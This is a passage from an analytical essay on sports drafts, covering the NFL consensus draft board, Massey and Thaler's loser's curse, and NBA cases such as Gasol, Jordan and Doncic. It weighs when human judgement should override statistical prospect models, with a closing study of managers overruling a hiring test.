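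But some clubs have evidence that the board overstates *p*. Eric DeCosta, general manager of the Baltimore Ravens, said that when his club ranked a player higher than the boards did, the player tended to be drafted close to where the Ravens had ranked him. The Carolina Panthers estimate *p* with their own model, which runs a million mock drafts. In 2026 it predicted a run on interior defensive linemen, so the club traded up from 51st to 49th to take Lee Hunter. No club took another player at that position until the 77th pick, though that does not show whether Hunter would still have been available at 51st.

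### Why a fall can be justified

When a player falls far below his place in the pooled ranking, the clubs that passed on him usually share a reason, because twenty clubs in a row are very unlikely to pass independently. The reason is often medical. Clubs have access to medical information that journalists do not, and the ranking can reflect only what its contributors have heard.

Even public news reaches a board slowly, because compilers include lists that analysts published weeks earlier. Suppose 100 analysts all rank a player 20th, and a bad scan of his knee becomes public a week before the draft. If 20 of them drop him to 120th and the rest leave their lists unchanged, his average rank falls only to 40th. A club whose doctors have seen the scan may have taken him off its list, but if he is still available at pick 70, he looks like a bargain on the board.

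A little arithmetic shows how much a fall can reveal. Assume that 10 per cent of highly ranked players have a serious problem that clubs know about and the public does not. Players with a problem fall a long way 60 per cent of the time, and the others 5 per cent of the time. Among players who fall a long way, the share with a problem is

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57 per cent

A club that can draft a player later than the pooled ranking predicted should therefore ask whether it knows why he fell. If its own doctors have examined him and the reason is minor, he may well be a bargain. If nobody at the club can explain the fall, the other clubs' decisions to pass on him are a warning. PFF gives examples of both outcomes. The receiver D.K. Metcalf fell in 2019 and became very productive for Seattle, while Randy Gregory, whom Dallas drafted as a supposed bargain, was worth less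 than a replacement player over six seasons with the club.

### Paying to choose early

Instead of reaching, a club that wants a particular player can trade up, giving another club several later picks for an earlier one. These trades show what clubs think the right to choose first is worth. Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, collected the draft-day trades of 1983 to 2008 and fitted a curve to more than 300 of them in which clubs exchanged only that year's picks. The value of pick *t*, relative to the first pick, came out as

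e^(−0.146 × (*t* − 1)^0.698)

The tenth pick is worth about half as much as the first, and the last pick of the first round about a fifth as much. By this curve, a club that trades up from the 17th pick to the 10th has to add roughly the 41st pick, which is early in the second round.

The prices of draft picks are very regular because clubs look them up. In 1991 Mike McCoy, an engineer and part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, drew up a price list from four years of trades. He wanted to describe what clubs had been giving up for picks, not to work out what the picks were worth. Staff who moved to other clubs took the list with them, and "The Chart" became the league's standard. Clubs were also impatient. To get a pick now, they gave up a pick one round higher the next year, which works out at an interest rate of 136 per cent a year.

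Massey and Thaler then estimated what the players were worth. They looked at veterans in their sixth to eighth seasons, who had been able to sell their services to any club, and worked out how much clubs paid for each level of past performance. A season without a start was worth about $0.9 million, an occasional starter's $1.9 million, a regular starter's $4.8 million, and a season that earned selection for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game, $8.2 million. They applied these values to young players and subtracted what each one earned:

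surplus value = value of performance − pay

The first player chosen performed best on average, but his pay was so high that he gave his club less surplus (the value he produced minus what he cost) than the last player of the first round. Surplus rose through the first round and peaked early in the second, at about $1 million a season. It averaged $1.17 million a season for second-round players and $1.02 million for first-round players. A club with the first pick could have traded it for four or more picks near the top of the second round, each yielding more surplus than the one it gave up. Massey and Thaler called this the loser's curse because the worst club receives the first pick.

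They blame several habits of judgement that push in the same direction, including the winner's curse, false consensus and making forecasts that are too extreme for the evidence. Over their first five years, first-round players had more seasons without a start (15.3 per cent) than Pro Bowl seasons (12.8 per cent), which should make clubs cautious about predicting stars. Scouts predicted exceptional careers more often than players achieved them, and among the players they expected to be superstars, higher ratings were not associated with better performance. Extra information may make this worse. In a classic psychology experiment, subjects read a patient's file in four instalments, and their confidence rose sharply with each one while their accuracy hardly changed.

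Clubs give up a lot to trade up, which makes sense only if they can tell good players from slightly less good ones. Massey and Thaler tested this by comparing each player with the next one drafted at his position, typically seven picks later. The earlier pick did better 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Their earlier paper, using starts per season, found 53 per cent over all rounds and 58 per cent in the first. When they compared first-round players with the fourth man taken after them at the same position, the figure rose to 69 per cent. The draft order is therefore a good guide to large differences between players but a poor guide to small ones.

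The New York Giants' choice in the 2004 draft shows how much a club can give up for a player it prefers. They could get the quarterback Eli Manning instead of Philip Rivers by trading a third-round pick that year and first- and fifth-round picks the next year. Or they could move down three places, receive a second-round pick, and probably still get another quarterback, Ben Roethlisberger. They chose Manning, which left them with four fewer picks than if they had moved down for Roethlisberger. All three quarterbacks had long careers.

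### What if a club wants only stars?

Massey and Thaler found that surplus still rose through the first round when they raised the value of the very best players, about seven a season, by 50 per cent and then by 100 per cent. They were testing the objection that clubs pick early to find a great player, who may be worth more than his pay suggests. They also found that trading down brought more games started without lowering the chance of getting a Pro Bowl player, and that clubs which followed this strategy won more games.

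Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, found that the curves hold up in more recent data but interpreted them differently. The charge of irrationality depends on assuming that general managers should maximise average surplus. If managers mainly want rare, elite players, the high price of early picks can be reasonable.

A simplified example shows how the better choice can change. An early pick has a 20 per cent chance of producing a star and a 40 per cent chance of producing an ordinary starter. A club can trade it for two later picks, each with a 7 per cent chance of producing a star and a 40 per cent chance of producing an ordinary starter. An ordinary starter is worth 2.

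| Value of a star | Early pick | Two later picks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.44 | Trade down |
| 13.3 | 3.47 | 3.47 | Equal |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.4 | Keep the early pick |

The two sides disagree about both the value of a star and the facts in the example. If two later picks bring as many stars as one early pick, as Massey and Thaler found for Pro Bowl players, then trading down is better whatever a star is worth. But their finding may not extend to players much rarer than that. Also, doubling the value of the top seven players makes them worth only about three and a half times as much as a regular starter, and someone who thinks a great quarterback decides championships might value one much more highly. So the prices do not prove that clubs are irrational. This reply doesn't affect the 52 per cent figure, which doesn't depend on what a club wants to maximise.

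### Are some clubs better at departing from the consensus?

Reaches usually fail, and *Flipping Coins in the War Room* (Massey, 2011) found no evidence that any club has a lasting advantage in the draft that might make its own reaches an exception. For the drafts of 1991 to 2006, Massey took each player's games started over his first five years, subtracted the long-run average for his pick, and averaged the results by club and year. A club that did better than expected one year was no more likely to do so the next (the correlation was −0.14, not statistically different from zero).

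Massey told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2013) that differences between clubs' results are "95-plus percent chance". Drafting does take skill, since early picks do better than late ones, but the clubs are about equally skilled. A small lasting difference between them could exist and be hard to detect, because each club makes only about seven picks a year and changes its staff often. A few successful reaches are therefore weak grounds for trusting a club's next one. Massey advised clubs to collect more picks, seek opinions from many independent people and be slow to give credit or blame.

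### The 2026 dispute

After the 2026 draft, reporters asked several general managers why they had strayed so far from the board. The table lists some of the picks they were asked about, along with three by the Ravens, who stayed close to the board with their earliest picks and then took some players earlier than it ranked them and others later.

| Club | Player | Pick | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
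| Jacksonville | Nate Boerkircher | 56 | Outside the top 300 |
| Jacksonville | Albert Regis | 81 | 150 |
| Jacksonville | Emmanuel Pregnon | 88 | 41 |
| San Francisco | De'Zhaun Stribling | 33 | 99 |
| San Francisco | Kaelon Black | 90 | 214 |
| Baltimore | Olaivavega Ioane | 14 | 13 |
| Baltimore | Matthew Hibner | 133 | 241 |
| Baltimore | Chandler Rivers | 162 | 86 |

James Gladstone, Jacksonville's general manager, answered that his club builds its own consensus, and that public rankings leave out how a player will fit a particular team. John Lynch of San Francisco said much the same. They have a point, because clubs interview players, see their medical records and know what role they want each player to fill. *NFL Draft consensus boards* grants this but warns that a club can become too insular to notice obvious outside signs.

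Freddie deBoer's *The Consensus Draft Board Debate is Sports Culture War at Its Worst* compares the board to an index fund, which buys the whole market instead of picking shares. He thinks the board is useful over many picks but a poor basis for ridiculing a single one. His best argument is that the analysts' errors are not independent, because they watch the same film, attend the same events and read one another's lists. Hasan himself has found clusters of near-identical rankings among his forecasters, which Zone Coverage reported in 2016 for the third year running.

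Shared errors can wipe out most of the benefit of averaging. If *n* analysts' errors correlate with one another at *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent analysts. With 100 analysts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. The same formula applies to Gladstone's and Lynch's internal consensus, though. A dozen scouts who work for one boss and discuss players all winter probably share more of their errors than a hundred strangers do.

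DeBoer is less convincing when he argues that clubs should depart from the board because about half of first-round picks disappoint. A low success rate for the board's favourites doesn't make other players more likely to succeed, and the results for large reaches suggest that the players clubs pick instead usually do no better.

He is right that a single pick proves little and that a long pattern of reaches is fairer to criticize, but even a pattern takes years to judge. By Hasan's figures, a quarter of large reaches beat their pick's usual value. An analyst would need about 25 large reaches to distinguish a club with that record from one whose reaches do as well as ordinary picks. A club has about three picks in the top 100 each year, so this would take at least eight years even if every one were a large reach, and few general managers keep their jobs that long.

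Some clubs now use the board as a check. Mike Potts of the Cincinnati Bengals has described comparing it with the club's own list and looking again at players the two rank very differently. As when scouts compare marks, the check is most useful if the club finishes its own list first. DeCosta said other clubs had seemed to draft more and more like the Ravens over the last three years or so, perhaps because they all use similar data and models, and he was not sure this was good. Because clubs consult the analysts and the analysts listen to clubs, the overlap between the board and the draft could rise above 80 per cent without either becoming more accurate.

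## When were people right to override a model, and when wrong?

Consensus boards stand in for rankings that clubs keep secret. For a few well-known picks, however, a model's ranking or projections are public, because an executive later described how his club's model had ranked the player or an analyst published a model's projections before the draft. These picks fall into four groups, depending on whether the club followed the model and whether its decision turned out well. Deference means following the model, either by taking a player it ranks highly or by passing on one it ranks low.

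| | The club gained | The club lost |
|---|---|---|
| Departed from the model | Good override | Bad override |
| Followed the model | Good deference | Bad deference |

The labels "right" and "wrong" describe results, and a foolish override can still succeed by luck. Each case therefore needs separate judgements of how the pick turned out and whether the club had a good reason at the time to override the model.

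### The Houston Rockets in 2007 and 2008

Daryl Morey joined the Houston Rockets in 2006 and soon introduced a model to predict how college players would do in the NBA. According to Lewis, his staff had to enter the statistics from 20 years of college games by hand. Points and rebounds per game were misleading because they depend on how long a player is on court and how fast his team plays. Rebounds per minute helped predict the careers of tall players, and steals per minute helped predict the careers of small players. Most other things the club examined, such as whether a player was left-handed or had grown up with both parents, predicted nothing.

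The model's first test was the 2007 draft. The model gave Houston an 8 per cent chance of finding a good player with the 26th pick and a 5 per cent chance with the 31st. The club got Aaron Brooks and Carl Landry, who both became starters. If the two chances were independent, the chance of both picks succeeding was 0.4 per cent. The club was right to defer to the model, but the success made it overconfident, and Morey said it "lulled us to sleep". RealGM's *2007 NBA Draft Recap* gives Landry's age as 23, which is old for a draft pick. The model gave too little weight to age, which nobody at the club had noticed yet, so it may have overrated Landry for the same reason it overrated a much worse player a year later.

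In the same draft the model rated Marc Gasol, a 22-year-old Spanish centre, highly. Houston's scouts had found a shirtless photograph in which he looked pudgy, and gave him a mocking nickname. Morey was in charge of a draft for the first time and did not argue, so the club passed on Gasol. He became a three-time All-Star, and Basketball Reference credits him with 85.3 career win shares, an estimate of how many wins he contributed to his teams. League records show that the Los Angeles Lakers drafted him 48th and traded him to the Memphis Grizzlies the following February, although Lewis writes that Memphis drafted him.

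Passing on Gasol was a bad override, though less clearly than the story suggests. Lewis does not say where the model ranked Gasol against Brooks and Landry. If it ranked him above either of them, the club overrode it with that pick. If it ranked him third, the club followed the model both times, and its mistake was not trading for another pick while 16 more players were taken. Other clubs also passed on Gasol, and 47 players were picked before him.

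In 2008 the club twice followed its model when it should have overridden it. The model's top-rated prospect was Joey Dorsey, a powerful forward from the University of Memphis, whom Morey described as close to a can't-miss prospect on the model's numbers. The club acquired him, but he was so poor in his first two exhibition games that Morey began to doubt the model. Dorsey played only 130 NBA games, although he later won the EuroLeague with a Greek club. The model also gave a low rating to DeAndre Jordan, a freshman centre at Texas A&M. One of the club's scouts wanted to draft him for his physical talent, but Morey followed the model, and Jordan became one of the best centres in the league.

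Lewis says Houston took Dorsey with the 25th pick, but league records again differ. Houston used that pick on Nicolas Batum, a French forward, and traded him to Portland in a three-club deal that brought back Donté Greene (the 28th pick) and Dorsey (the 33rd). The table gives Basketball Reference's figures up to April 2024. Value over replacement compares a player with a readily available substitute.

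| Player | Pick | Minutes played | Win shares | Value over replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Batum | 25 | 31,269 | 70.4 | 27.8 |
| Donté Greene | 28 | 4,259 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Joey Dorsey | 33 | 1,488 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| DeAndre Jordan | 35 | 27,176 | 97.0 | 22.0 |

Lewis describes the mistakes over Dorsey and Jordan separately, but the correct pick numbers show that they were linked. Jordan was drafted two places after Dorsey, so he was still available at the pick that brought Dorsey to Houston. Overriding the model to take Jordan, the scout's choice, at that point would have gained Houston about 94 win shares, assuming he had developed the same way there.

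Lewis's account also leaves out a third player, Batum, whom Houston traded for a second-round pick in the following year's draft and two players who produced 4.4 win shares between them. Missing Jordan was the bigger loss by win shares, but giving up Batum was the bigger loss by value over replacement, which ranks Jordan fifth in his draft class instead of second. Nothing public shows how the model ranked Batum. According to the basketball news site RealGM, Morey explained the trade that night by saying that the club needed "size, athleticism, and shooting" and that Greene had all three. Later accounts leave out Greene's failure.

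### How the club changed its model

Morey traced the Dorsey mistake to age. Dorsey was 24 when he was drafted and had built his college record against players several years younger. When the club gave age more weight, the model rated Dorsey a weak prospect and made better predictions for nearly every other player in the database. Morey also noticed that some college players did far better against weak opponents than against strong ones. The club gave more weight to games against strong opponents, which improved the predictions again.

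Analysts who change a model after a failure can easily design a change that explains only that failure. That is somewhat less likely here because the new weights also worked better for nearly all the other players, and because age matters in drafts in other sports too. Lewis does not say whether the club tested the new weights on drafts it had not used to choose them.

Jordan was harder to explain. He had been an outstanding high school player, but he disliked his college coach, did not want to be in college, and had little effect in his single year there. His college statistics did not reflect his ability because he had not been trying, and there were no useful high school statistics. The club decided it had relied too heavily on college performance and too little on physical ability. It began to measure how quickly a player left the ground as well as how high he jumped, and the speed of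 his first two steps as well as his overall speed. It also asked scouts to rate particular skills, such as shooting and offensive rebounding, because someone had to judge how a player's physical gifts would work against better opponents.

In both cases the club fixed its model rather than trusting scouts more when they disagreed with it. Giving more weight to the scout's enthusiasm for Jordan in 2008 would have been hard to justify at the time, since Morey had found no evidence that any of his scouts predicted better than the others.

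### Luka Doncic and the 2018 draft

Morey told his stories years later, and nobody outside the club can check what its model showed. The 2018 draft is a better test because ESPN's *Ultimate NBA mock draft* (2018) published a statistical projection for each prospect. *Deandre Ayton, Luka Doncic Top ESPN's 'Ultimate Grade A' 2018 NBA Mock* (Chiari, 2018) reported on the mock draft two days before the real draft, so hindsight cannot have influenced the numbers. Luka Doncic was a 19-year-old Slovenian guard who had already won major titles with Real Madrid.

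| Prospect | Projected wins above replacement | Rank by projection | Actual pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luka Doncic | 5.8 | 1 | 3 |
| Deandre Ayton | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Trae Young | 3.0 | 3 | 5 |
| Jaren Jackson Jr. | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Michael Porter Jr. | 2.7 | 5 | 14 |
| Marvin Bagley III | 1.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Shai Gilgeous-Alexander | 1.2 | 20 | 11 |

The gap between Doncic and Ayton was larger than the gap between Ayton and Bagley, who ranked 14th. Yet Phoenix took Ayton first and the Sacramento Kings took Bagley second. Even ESPN's own writers, choosing the best pick for each club, chose Ayton for Phoenix, though they chose Doncic for Sacramento.

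Vlade Divac, Sacramento's general manager, told reporters that Bagley was the better player and a better fit for the team. "It was an easy choice for us," he said (Stroggylakis, 2018, *Divac on why Kings didn't pick Doncic*). Later reporting in RealGM's *Kings Ownership Supported Drafting Luka Doncic* suggests more disagreement inside the club. The owners favoured Doncic, but Divac and two colleagues thought Bagley had more room to improve and worried that Doncic, who likes to have the ball, would get in the way of De'Aaron Fox, their young point guard.

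According to Basketball Reference, by April 2024 Doncic had played 400 games and averaged 28.7 points, while Bagley had played 258 and averaged 13.0. Bagley's injuries were partly bad luck, but his win shares per minute were also well below Ayton's, so he was the weaker player even when fit. Judged against ESPN's projections, Sacramento's override was bad, though the club's own model, if it had one, may have ranked the players differently.

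A club needs a strong reason to override a model that projects a gap of 4.3 wins. If Sacramento's own estimates were as accurate as ESPN's and the errors were independent, the best forecast would have been the average of the two. The club would then have had to rate Bagley 4.3 wins above Doncic just to make the two players level.

The Atlanta Hawks took Doncic third and traded him to Dallas for Young and a first-round pick in the next year's draft, according to Heavy's *Vlade Divac Explains Why Kings Passed on Luka Doncic*. Young's projection was 2.8 wins below Doncic's, so to break even Atlanta needed the extra pick to bring a player as promising as Jackson, the fourth-best prospect of 2018. Even this comparison overstates the trade's value to Atlanta, because the team would be using two places to match what Doncic was projected to provide in one.

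The same projections also give an example of a good override. When the 11th pick came up, Porter was the highest-ranked player left, but the Los Angeles Clippers moved up one place to get Gilgeous-Alexander, whom the projection ranked 20th. One of ESPN's scouts had written that Gilgeous-Alexander might turn out to be the best lead guard in the draft. He was named the league's Most Valuable Player in 2025.

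Clubs had a specific reason to avoid Porter, who had undergone back surgery. ESPN noted that clubs with access to his medical records could assess the risk better than its model could. He missed his entire first season and later became a starter on a championship team in Denver. The Clippers passed on him again with the 13th pick and took Jerome Robinson, who played only a small part in the league. They presumably passed on Porter both times for the same medical reason, but one override turned out excellent and the other poor because the results also depended on whom they picked instead.

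### A missing fact or a vivid impression

Houston had good reason to override its model on Jordan but not on Gasol. The scout who wanted Jordan could point to physical gifts that the model did not measure, and people who knew Jordan could explain why his college record was misleading. The staff who laughed at Gasol were reacting to his weight in a photograph, but his weight had already affected how he played, so his statistics reflected it.

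An override needs a fact that changes the forecast, and the size of the change is

expected wins given the record and the fact − expected wins given the record alone

If the record already reflects the fact, the two terms are equal and the adjustment should be zero. A club that adjusts anyway counts the fact twice. For example, a heavy centre's weight might reduce his value by 2 wins because he tires and rebounds less. His statistics already reflect this, so the model rates him at 6 wins instead of 8. If the staff look at his photograph and subtract another 2, he falls to 4, below a player worth 5.

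The photograph might even have justified a higher estimate of Gasol. NBC Sports' *Rockets nicknamed Marc Gasol 'Man Boobs' in 2007* argues that he had produced good results while out of shape, so he could improve by getting fit, which a lean player could not. That is reasonable, but someone in 2007 could have argued just as confidently that an overweight 22-year-old did not work hard enough. We would need the records of other overweight prospects to know which argument is usually right.

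Private workouts tempt a club in the same way. Morey gives the example of a player who made 90 per cent of his free throws in college but misses six in a row in front of the staff. If he had made 360 out of 400, the six misses would lower his record only to 360 out of 406, or 88.7 per cent. Morey told his staff to give such results very little weight. One scout found this so difficult that he asked the club to stop holding workouts.

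A 90 per cent shooter should miss six in a row only about once in a million sets of six shots. A run that unlikely is a reason to ask whether he has hurt his wrist. An injury would be a fact missing from the record that a club could confirm with an examination, whereas the feeling that he "can't shoot" is a poor summary of six shots.

### When the vivid games really did matter

March Madness, the college basketball knockout tournament, provides the clearest test of whether clubs are right to react to vivid performances. It takes place each spring, shortly before the draft, and draws large television audiences. A player who scores heavily in three or four of these games often rises in the draft, and critics suspect that clubs overreact.

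Ichniowski and Preston (2017), in *Does March Madness lead to irrational exuberance in the NBA draft?*, studied college and professional performance from 1997 to 2010. They found that unexpected team wins and unexpected scoring in the college tournament changed where clubs drafted a player, allowing for his place in mock drafts made before it began. The players' later NBA performance indicated that clubs were not overreacting and, if anything, gave the tournament too little weight. Players whose draft position had risen after unexpectedly good games were also more likely than others to become one of the league's rare superstars.

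On average, these clubs were right to depart from season-long records in response to a few exciting games. Clubs give early picks some extra playing time, which could improve these players' results a little, but extra minutes alone seldom turn an ordinary player into a superstar. Superstars are so rare that the result about them must rest on few players, though the finding that clubs did not overreact draws on many more.

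The study is awkward for a simple rule against vivid impressions, because tournament games are part of the season's statistics. A model that averages a player's games does count them, but as if they were ordinary ones. Take a player who averages 15 points over 30 games and then 22 over four tournament games. His average rises only to 15.8. If tournament games are three times as informative, because the opponents are better, the weighted average is

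(30 × 15 + 3 × 4 × 22) ÷ (30 + 3 × 4) = 714 ÷ 42 = 17.0

So scouts who were excited by the tournament may have been responding to something real that the average had diluted. Houston found much the same when it gave more weight to games against strong opponents. A repeated pattern like this belongs in the formula, where the correction applies to every player. If a club leaves it to individual scouts, some will apply it only to players they like.

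Models also miss fewer facts over time. In 2008 no one had useful high school statistics and Jordan's best years went unrecorded, so a scout who had seen him at 17 had information that a model could not use. Ten years later, Porter had barely played in college, but ESPN's model ranked him fifth because it could use his results from a national competition for high school players. A scout who had seen Porter at 17 was therefore much less likely to have information that the model lacked.

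### Character reports

A judgement about character easily passes the first part of the test, because models rarely measure character. Sacramento's decision to pass on Luka Doncic shows why that is not enough. *Vlade Divac, Kings Passed on Luka Doncic Because of His Dad* (Polacek, 2019) cites the ESPN reporter Tim MacMahon, who understood that Divac's closeness to Doncic and opinion of the player's father had affected the choice. MacMahon was relaying what he had heard, and Divac publicly gave a different explanation. If the report is right, Divac's information was fully private, since few other general managers knew the family. But it was about the father, and there is no obvious reason it should have predicted the son's career.

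Houston had a more relevant piece of information in 2007. Sean Williams was an exceptional shot-blocker, but his college team had suspended him after an arrest for marijuana possession. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. His agent let him do a practice interview with the Rockets and no other club. When the Rockets asked why he had avoided trouble in his third year, Williams said the college had stopped testing him. This information was specific and came from the player himself, and other clubs did not have it. New Jersey drafted Williams in the first round before Houston's first pick, so Houston never had to decide how much weight to give the interview. He played 137 games in the NBA.

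Most of what clubs learn in interviews is much vaguer. Joey Dorsey was funny and charming in his. Morey came to think of interviews as magic shows, and he attended them partly because the owner would fire him if a player he had never met turned out to have a terrible problem. The Rockets asked every player the same scripted questions and compared the answers with those of about a thousand others. Morey also hired a series of psychologists and found them useless. Despite these efforts, the club found few measures of character that predicted performance.

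A made-up comparison shows how much the quality of information matters. Suppose 5 per cent of prospects have a problem serious enough to end a career. The club gets a bad character report on 60 per cent of players with such a problem, and on 15 per cent of those without one, because rivals gossip and coaches bear grudges. A medical scan looks bad for 90 per cent of players with the problem and 1 per cent of those without it. A player is worth 6 wins without the problem and none with it, and the club's alternative is worth 1.5 wins.

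| What the club learns | Chance of a serious problem | Expected wins | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5.7 | Take him |
| Bad character report | 17% | 5.0 | Take him |
| Bad medical scan | 83% | 1.0 | Take the alternative |

The character report should lower the club's estimate a little, enough to decide between two players who were nearly level but not to overcome a gap like the one between Doncic and Bagley.

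The concern that Doncic and Fox would fit poorly together is a different kind of hard case. It was specific and relevant to winning, and the ESPN projection did not account for it. Fox did improve greatly the following season, when he had the ball to himself. But the concern may have been correct and still too small to justify the override, since two guards who share the ball somewhat awkwardly can help a team more than one of them playing beside a weaker forward. Sacramento would have needed to estimate how many wins it would lose to the poor fit and compare that with 4.3.

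Some objections to a player have nothing to do with forecasting. Lewis describes a prospect who had been arrested for domestic violence. His agent had called the arrest a misunderstanding, but the player told the Rockets that he had put his hands around his girlfriend's neck and squeezed. A club can refuse to employ such a player no matter how many games he would win. That decision is about what the club wants, so his later career cannot prove it right or wrong.

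### What famous cases leave out

These decisions look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Divac called his choice easy the day after the draft, and years later said he would probably take Doncic if he could go back, as Sports Illustrated reports. His change of mind shows only that he has seen how the two careers went. Once Gasol was an All-Star, the nickname looked like the cause of the mistake, but people don't retell the jokes that scouts presumably also made about heavy players who failed.

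Scouting stories reach the public because the result was extreme. If each of the NBA's 30 clubs has eight scouts, and each scout champions one player a year whom the club's model ranks low, that makes 240 such picks a year. If only 1 per cent of those players become stars, two or three scouts a year will have a story about the player the model missed, and the other 237 or so will have none. ESPN's mock draft records some of the usual failures. The scout who praised Gilgeous-Alexander also wrote that Lonnie Walker had as much potential as any guard in the draft, and a colleague thought Mohamed Bamba had a real chance to become the best player of the year. Walker and Bamba have had modest careers.

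People also remember a model's successes more than its misses. They repeat the story of Doncic's projection because he became a superstar. The same projections ranked Gilgeous-Alexander below 19 other prospects, but few people mention that when they praise the model.

Many overrides also leave no record. Morey's model rated Gasol highly, and he never explicitly overruled it. The staff laughed, he kept quiet, and the club took other players. Nobody would know about the rating if he had not told the story. A scout may talk a player down in January, and by June the club no longer discusses him. An analyst may change an input because a result looks odd, so the ranking agrees with the staff before anyone compares the two. Clubs can lose track of both good and bad overrides this way, and they are likely to remember the ones that flatter whoever is telling the story.

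Another gap in the evidence is the players a club decided not to take, because normally no one reports that a team was right to pass on someone. The Rockets had no statistics at all on Satnam Singh, a 7-foot-2 teenager from Punjab whom they interviewed in 2015, and Morey passed on him because he disliked betting without data. Dallas drafted Singh in the second round, and he never played an NBA game. Morey's decision was sensible and turned out well, but it is known only because Lewis was writing a book about the club.

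### How many overrides would settle the question?

A club that recorded everything would still have to wait. Say it scores each override as a success if the player it took had a better career than the player its model ranked first. If its staff added nothing, and the two players were close together on the ranking, about half the overrides would succeed. Now suppose the staff do have some skill and succeed 55 per cent of the time. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent risk of seeing skill that is not there and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting skill that is. The number of overrides needed is

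((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50))² ≈ 780

An NBA club has about two picks a year, and even with trades, three overrides a year that it could score would be a lot. At that rate it would need 260 years to make 780 of them.

| True success rate | Overrides needed | One club, three a year | Thirty clubs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 260 years | 9 years |
| 60% | 190 | 65 years | 2 years |
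| 70% | 47 | 16 years | 6 months |

None of these figures include the several years it takes for careers to develop. Pooling the clubs' data makes the question answerable, but only for NBA clubs in general. Houston still would not learn whether its own staff were good at overriding the model, and they would probably have changed jobs by then.

Counting successes also ignores their size. A club that gained 2 wins on 55 per cent of its overrides and lost 4 on each of the rest would lose an average of 0.7 wins per override. Measuring the wins gained avoids that problem, but the club would still wait as long for an answer because careers vary so much. The six players taken from 31st to 36th in 2008 finished with 18.8, −0.1, 2.9, 32.3, 97.0 and 20.9 win shares. If that spread is typical, the difference between two such players has a standard deviation of about 50, and a club would again need nearly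 800 overrides to detect an average gain of 5 win shares, which is substantial. Jordan's 97.0 is unusually high for a second-round pick, so the true requirement is probably lower, but still in the hundreds.

Morey's own record shows how hard it is to tell skill from luck. Over ten years, his draft picks did better than those of three-quarters of the other clubs, after allowing for where they were picked. A club would have about a one in four chance of ranking that high by luck alone. Morey compared himself to a card counter who has tilted the odds slightly in his favour but can play only a few hands.

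A club can collect evidence faster if it also scores disagreements it never acted on, because careers are public and it can check its staff's opinions about players whom other clubs drafted. If the staff and the model clearly disagreed about 20 pairs of players in each draft, and the club had recorded both rankings beforehand, the 780 comparisons would take 39 years instead of 260. The comparisons would overlap where the same player appeared in several pairs, so the real time would be somewhat longer. If the staff's true success rate were 60 per cent, showing that they did better than chance would take about ten years.

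## Which rules for overriding have been tested?

A single club would need decades to learn from its own picks whether its overrides help, so clubs have mostly adopted rules because they sounded sensible. Researchers who study hiring, courts and child welfare have far more decisions to examine, and some have measured what happens when people overrule a model.

### Rules that clubs adopted

The best-known rules are Daryl Morey's at the Houston Rockets. He banned nicknames after his staff's mockery of Marc Gasol contributed to the club's decision not to draft him. He also noticed that scouts liked prospects who looked like a current star. After Stephen Curry succeeded, guards who resembled him began telling clubs they played like him, and clubs became more likely to draft them. Morey then let his staff compare a prospect only with players of a different race. According to Lewis, the staff stopped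 seeing resemblances, which suggests that many of their comparisons had depended on appearance. Nobody measured whether their forecasts improved.

Morey also had his scouts and the model put a draft-pick value on each Houston player before the draft. This rule followed a trade in which Toronto offered a high first-round pick for Kyle Lowry, the backup point guard. The staff were about to refuse when one executive pointed out that if they already had the pick, they wouldn't even consider giving it up for Lowry. Houston made the trade and later used the pick to help get James Harden, a superstar. The staff then reviewed five years of decisions and found that they had regularly overvalued their own players, which economists call the endowment effect. This rule has more support than the nickname ban because it came from a review of several trades, but the staff did that review themselves, with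 hindsight, and Lewis gives no figures.

Morey's instruction to give private workouts little weight makes sense arithmetically, since a few shots barely change a record of several hundred. But each scout had to do the weighting in his head, and at least one said he couldn't. Warning people about a bias generally seems to do little to prevent it. Morey's teacher in a Harvard course asked the class to write down the last two digits of their phone numbers and then estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People with higher digits gave higher estimates. She explained the effect and repeated the exercise with another example, and the same thing happened.

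Many baseball clubs send a second scout to check the first. The evidence for this is indirect but better, because the average of independent ratings is more reliable than a single rating. The gain may be smaller than the calculation from the Dutch scouts' ratings suggested, since a second scout usually travels only when someone at the club already likes the player, and the scout probably knows that. Baseball Prospectus has suggested a formal evaluation of how clubs scout, but little public research of that kind exists.

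Having scouts write down their ratings before they talk protects the independence that makes a second opinion useful. The researchers at the Dutch academy kept the scouts from talking but had no group that talked, so they could not measure the benefit. Lewis does not mention such a rule at Houston, and no club seems to have published a comparison. The Rockets' good draft record under Morey does not show whether any of his rules helped.

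### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after that stayed about 25 per cent longer. This mattered because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of their workers left within about 99 days.

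The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. They then divided the count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager has hired the yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. The maximum is 22, from hiring both reds and two yellows, so the manager's exception rate is 2 ÷ 22, or 9 per cent.

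The average exception rate was 22 per cent across 91,000 hires by 445 managers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, that manager's hires stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

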